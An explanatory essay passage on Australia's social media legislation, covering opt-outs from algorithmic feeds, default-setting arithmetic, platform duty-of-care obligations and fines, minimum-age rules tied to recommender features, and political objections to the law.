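Most experts thought it would be better for Australia's draft law to keep algorithmic recommendations off until users asked for them, according to Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* reports that the Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, also called for explicit consent. Suppose 20% of users would turn recommendations off when asked, 30% would keep them, and 50% would dismiss the notice unread. Then 20% would end up with a feed of accounts they follow if recommendations were on by default, and 70% would if they were off by default. We can't tell from either figure which feed the 50% who dismissed the notice would prefer on reflection.

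The Australian law also covers design more broadly. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reports that platforms must assess their risks in writing every year and flag major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms. They must also protect under-18s from addictive features. A company that breaches its duty faces a fine of up to A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and users can sue. The risk assessments could prompt platforms to run long experiments and regret surveys they would otherwise skip, but only if the regulator refuses to accept engagement figures as evidence of safety.

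Under Australia's separate minimum-age rules, in force since December 2025, a recommender system can be a reason to keep children off a service. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Updates to social media minimum age rules* defines the restricted platforms by features such as account-based recommender systems, endless feeds, visible likes and disappearing posts. A company that wanted to admit younger users would therefore have a reason to build a service without those features.

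ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the Digital Duty of Care Act "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador argued that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. That objection is stronger against duties to suppress harmful content than against letting users choose their feed, which removes no posts.

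Choosing a feed does not limit what a platform may infer about a user. GeekRadar notes that selecting the "following" feed does not, by itself, tell users what information the app collects. Someone could turn off recommendations while the platform continued to estimate how easily it could bring them back, based on when they use the app and which notifications they open.
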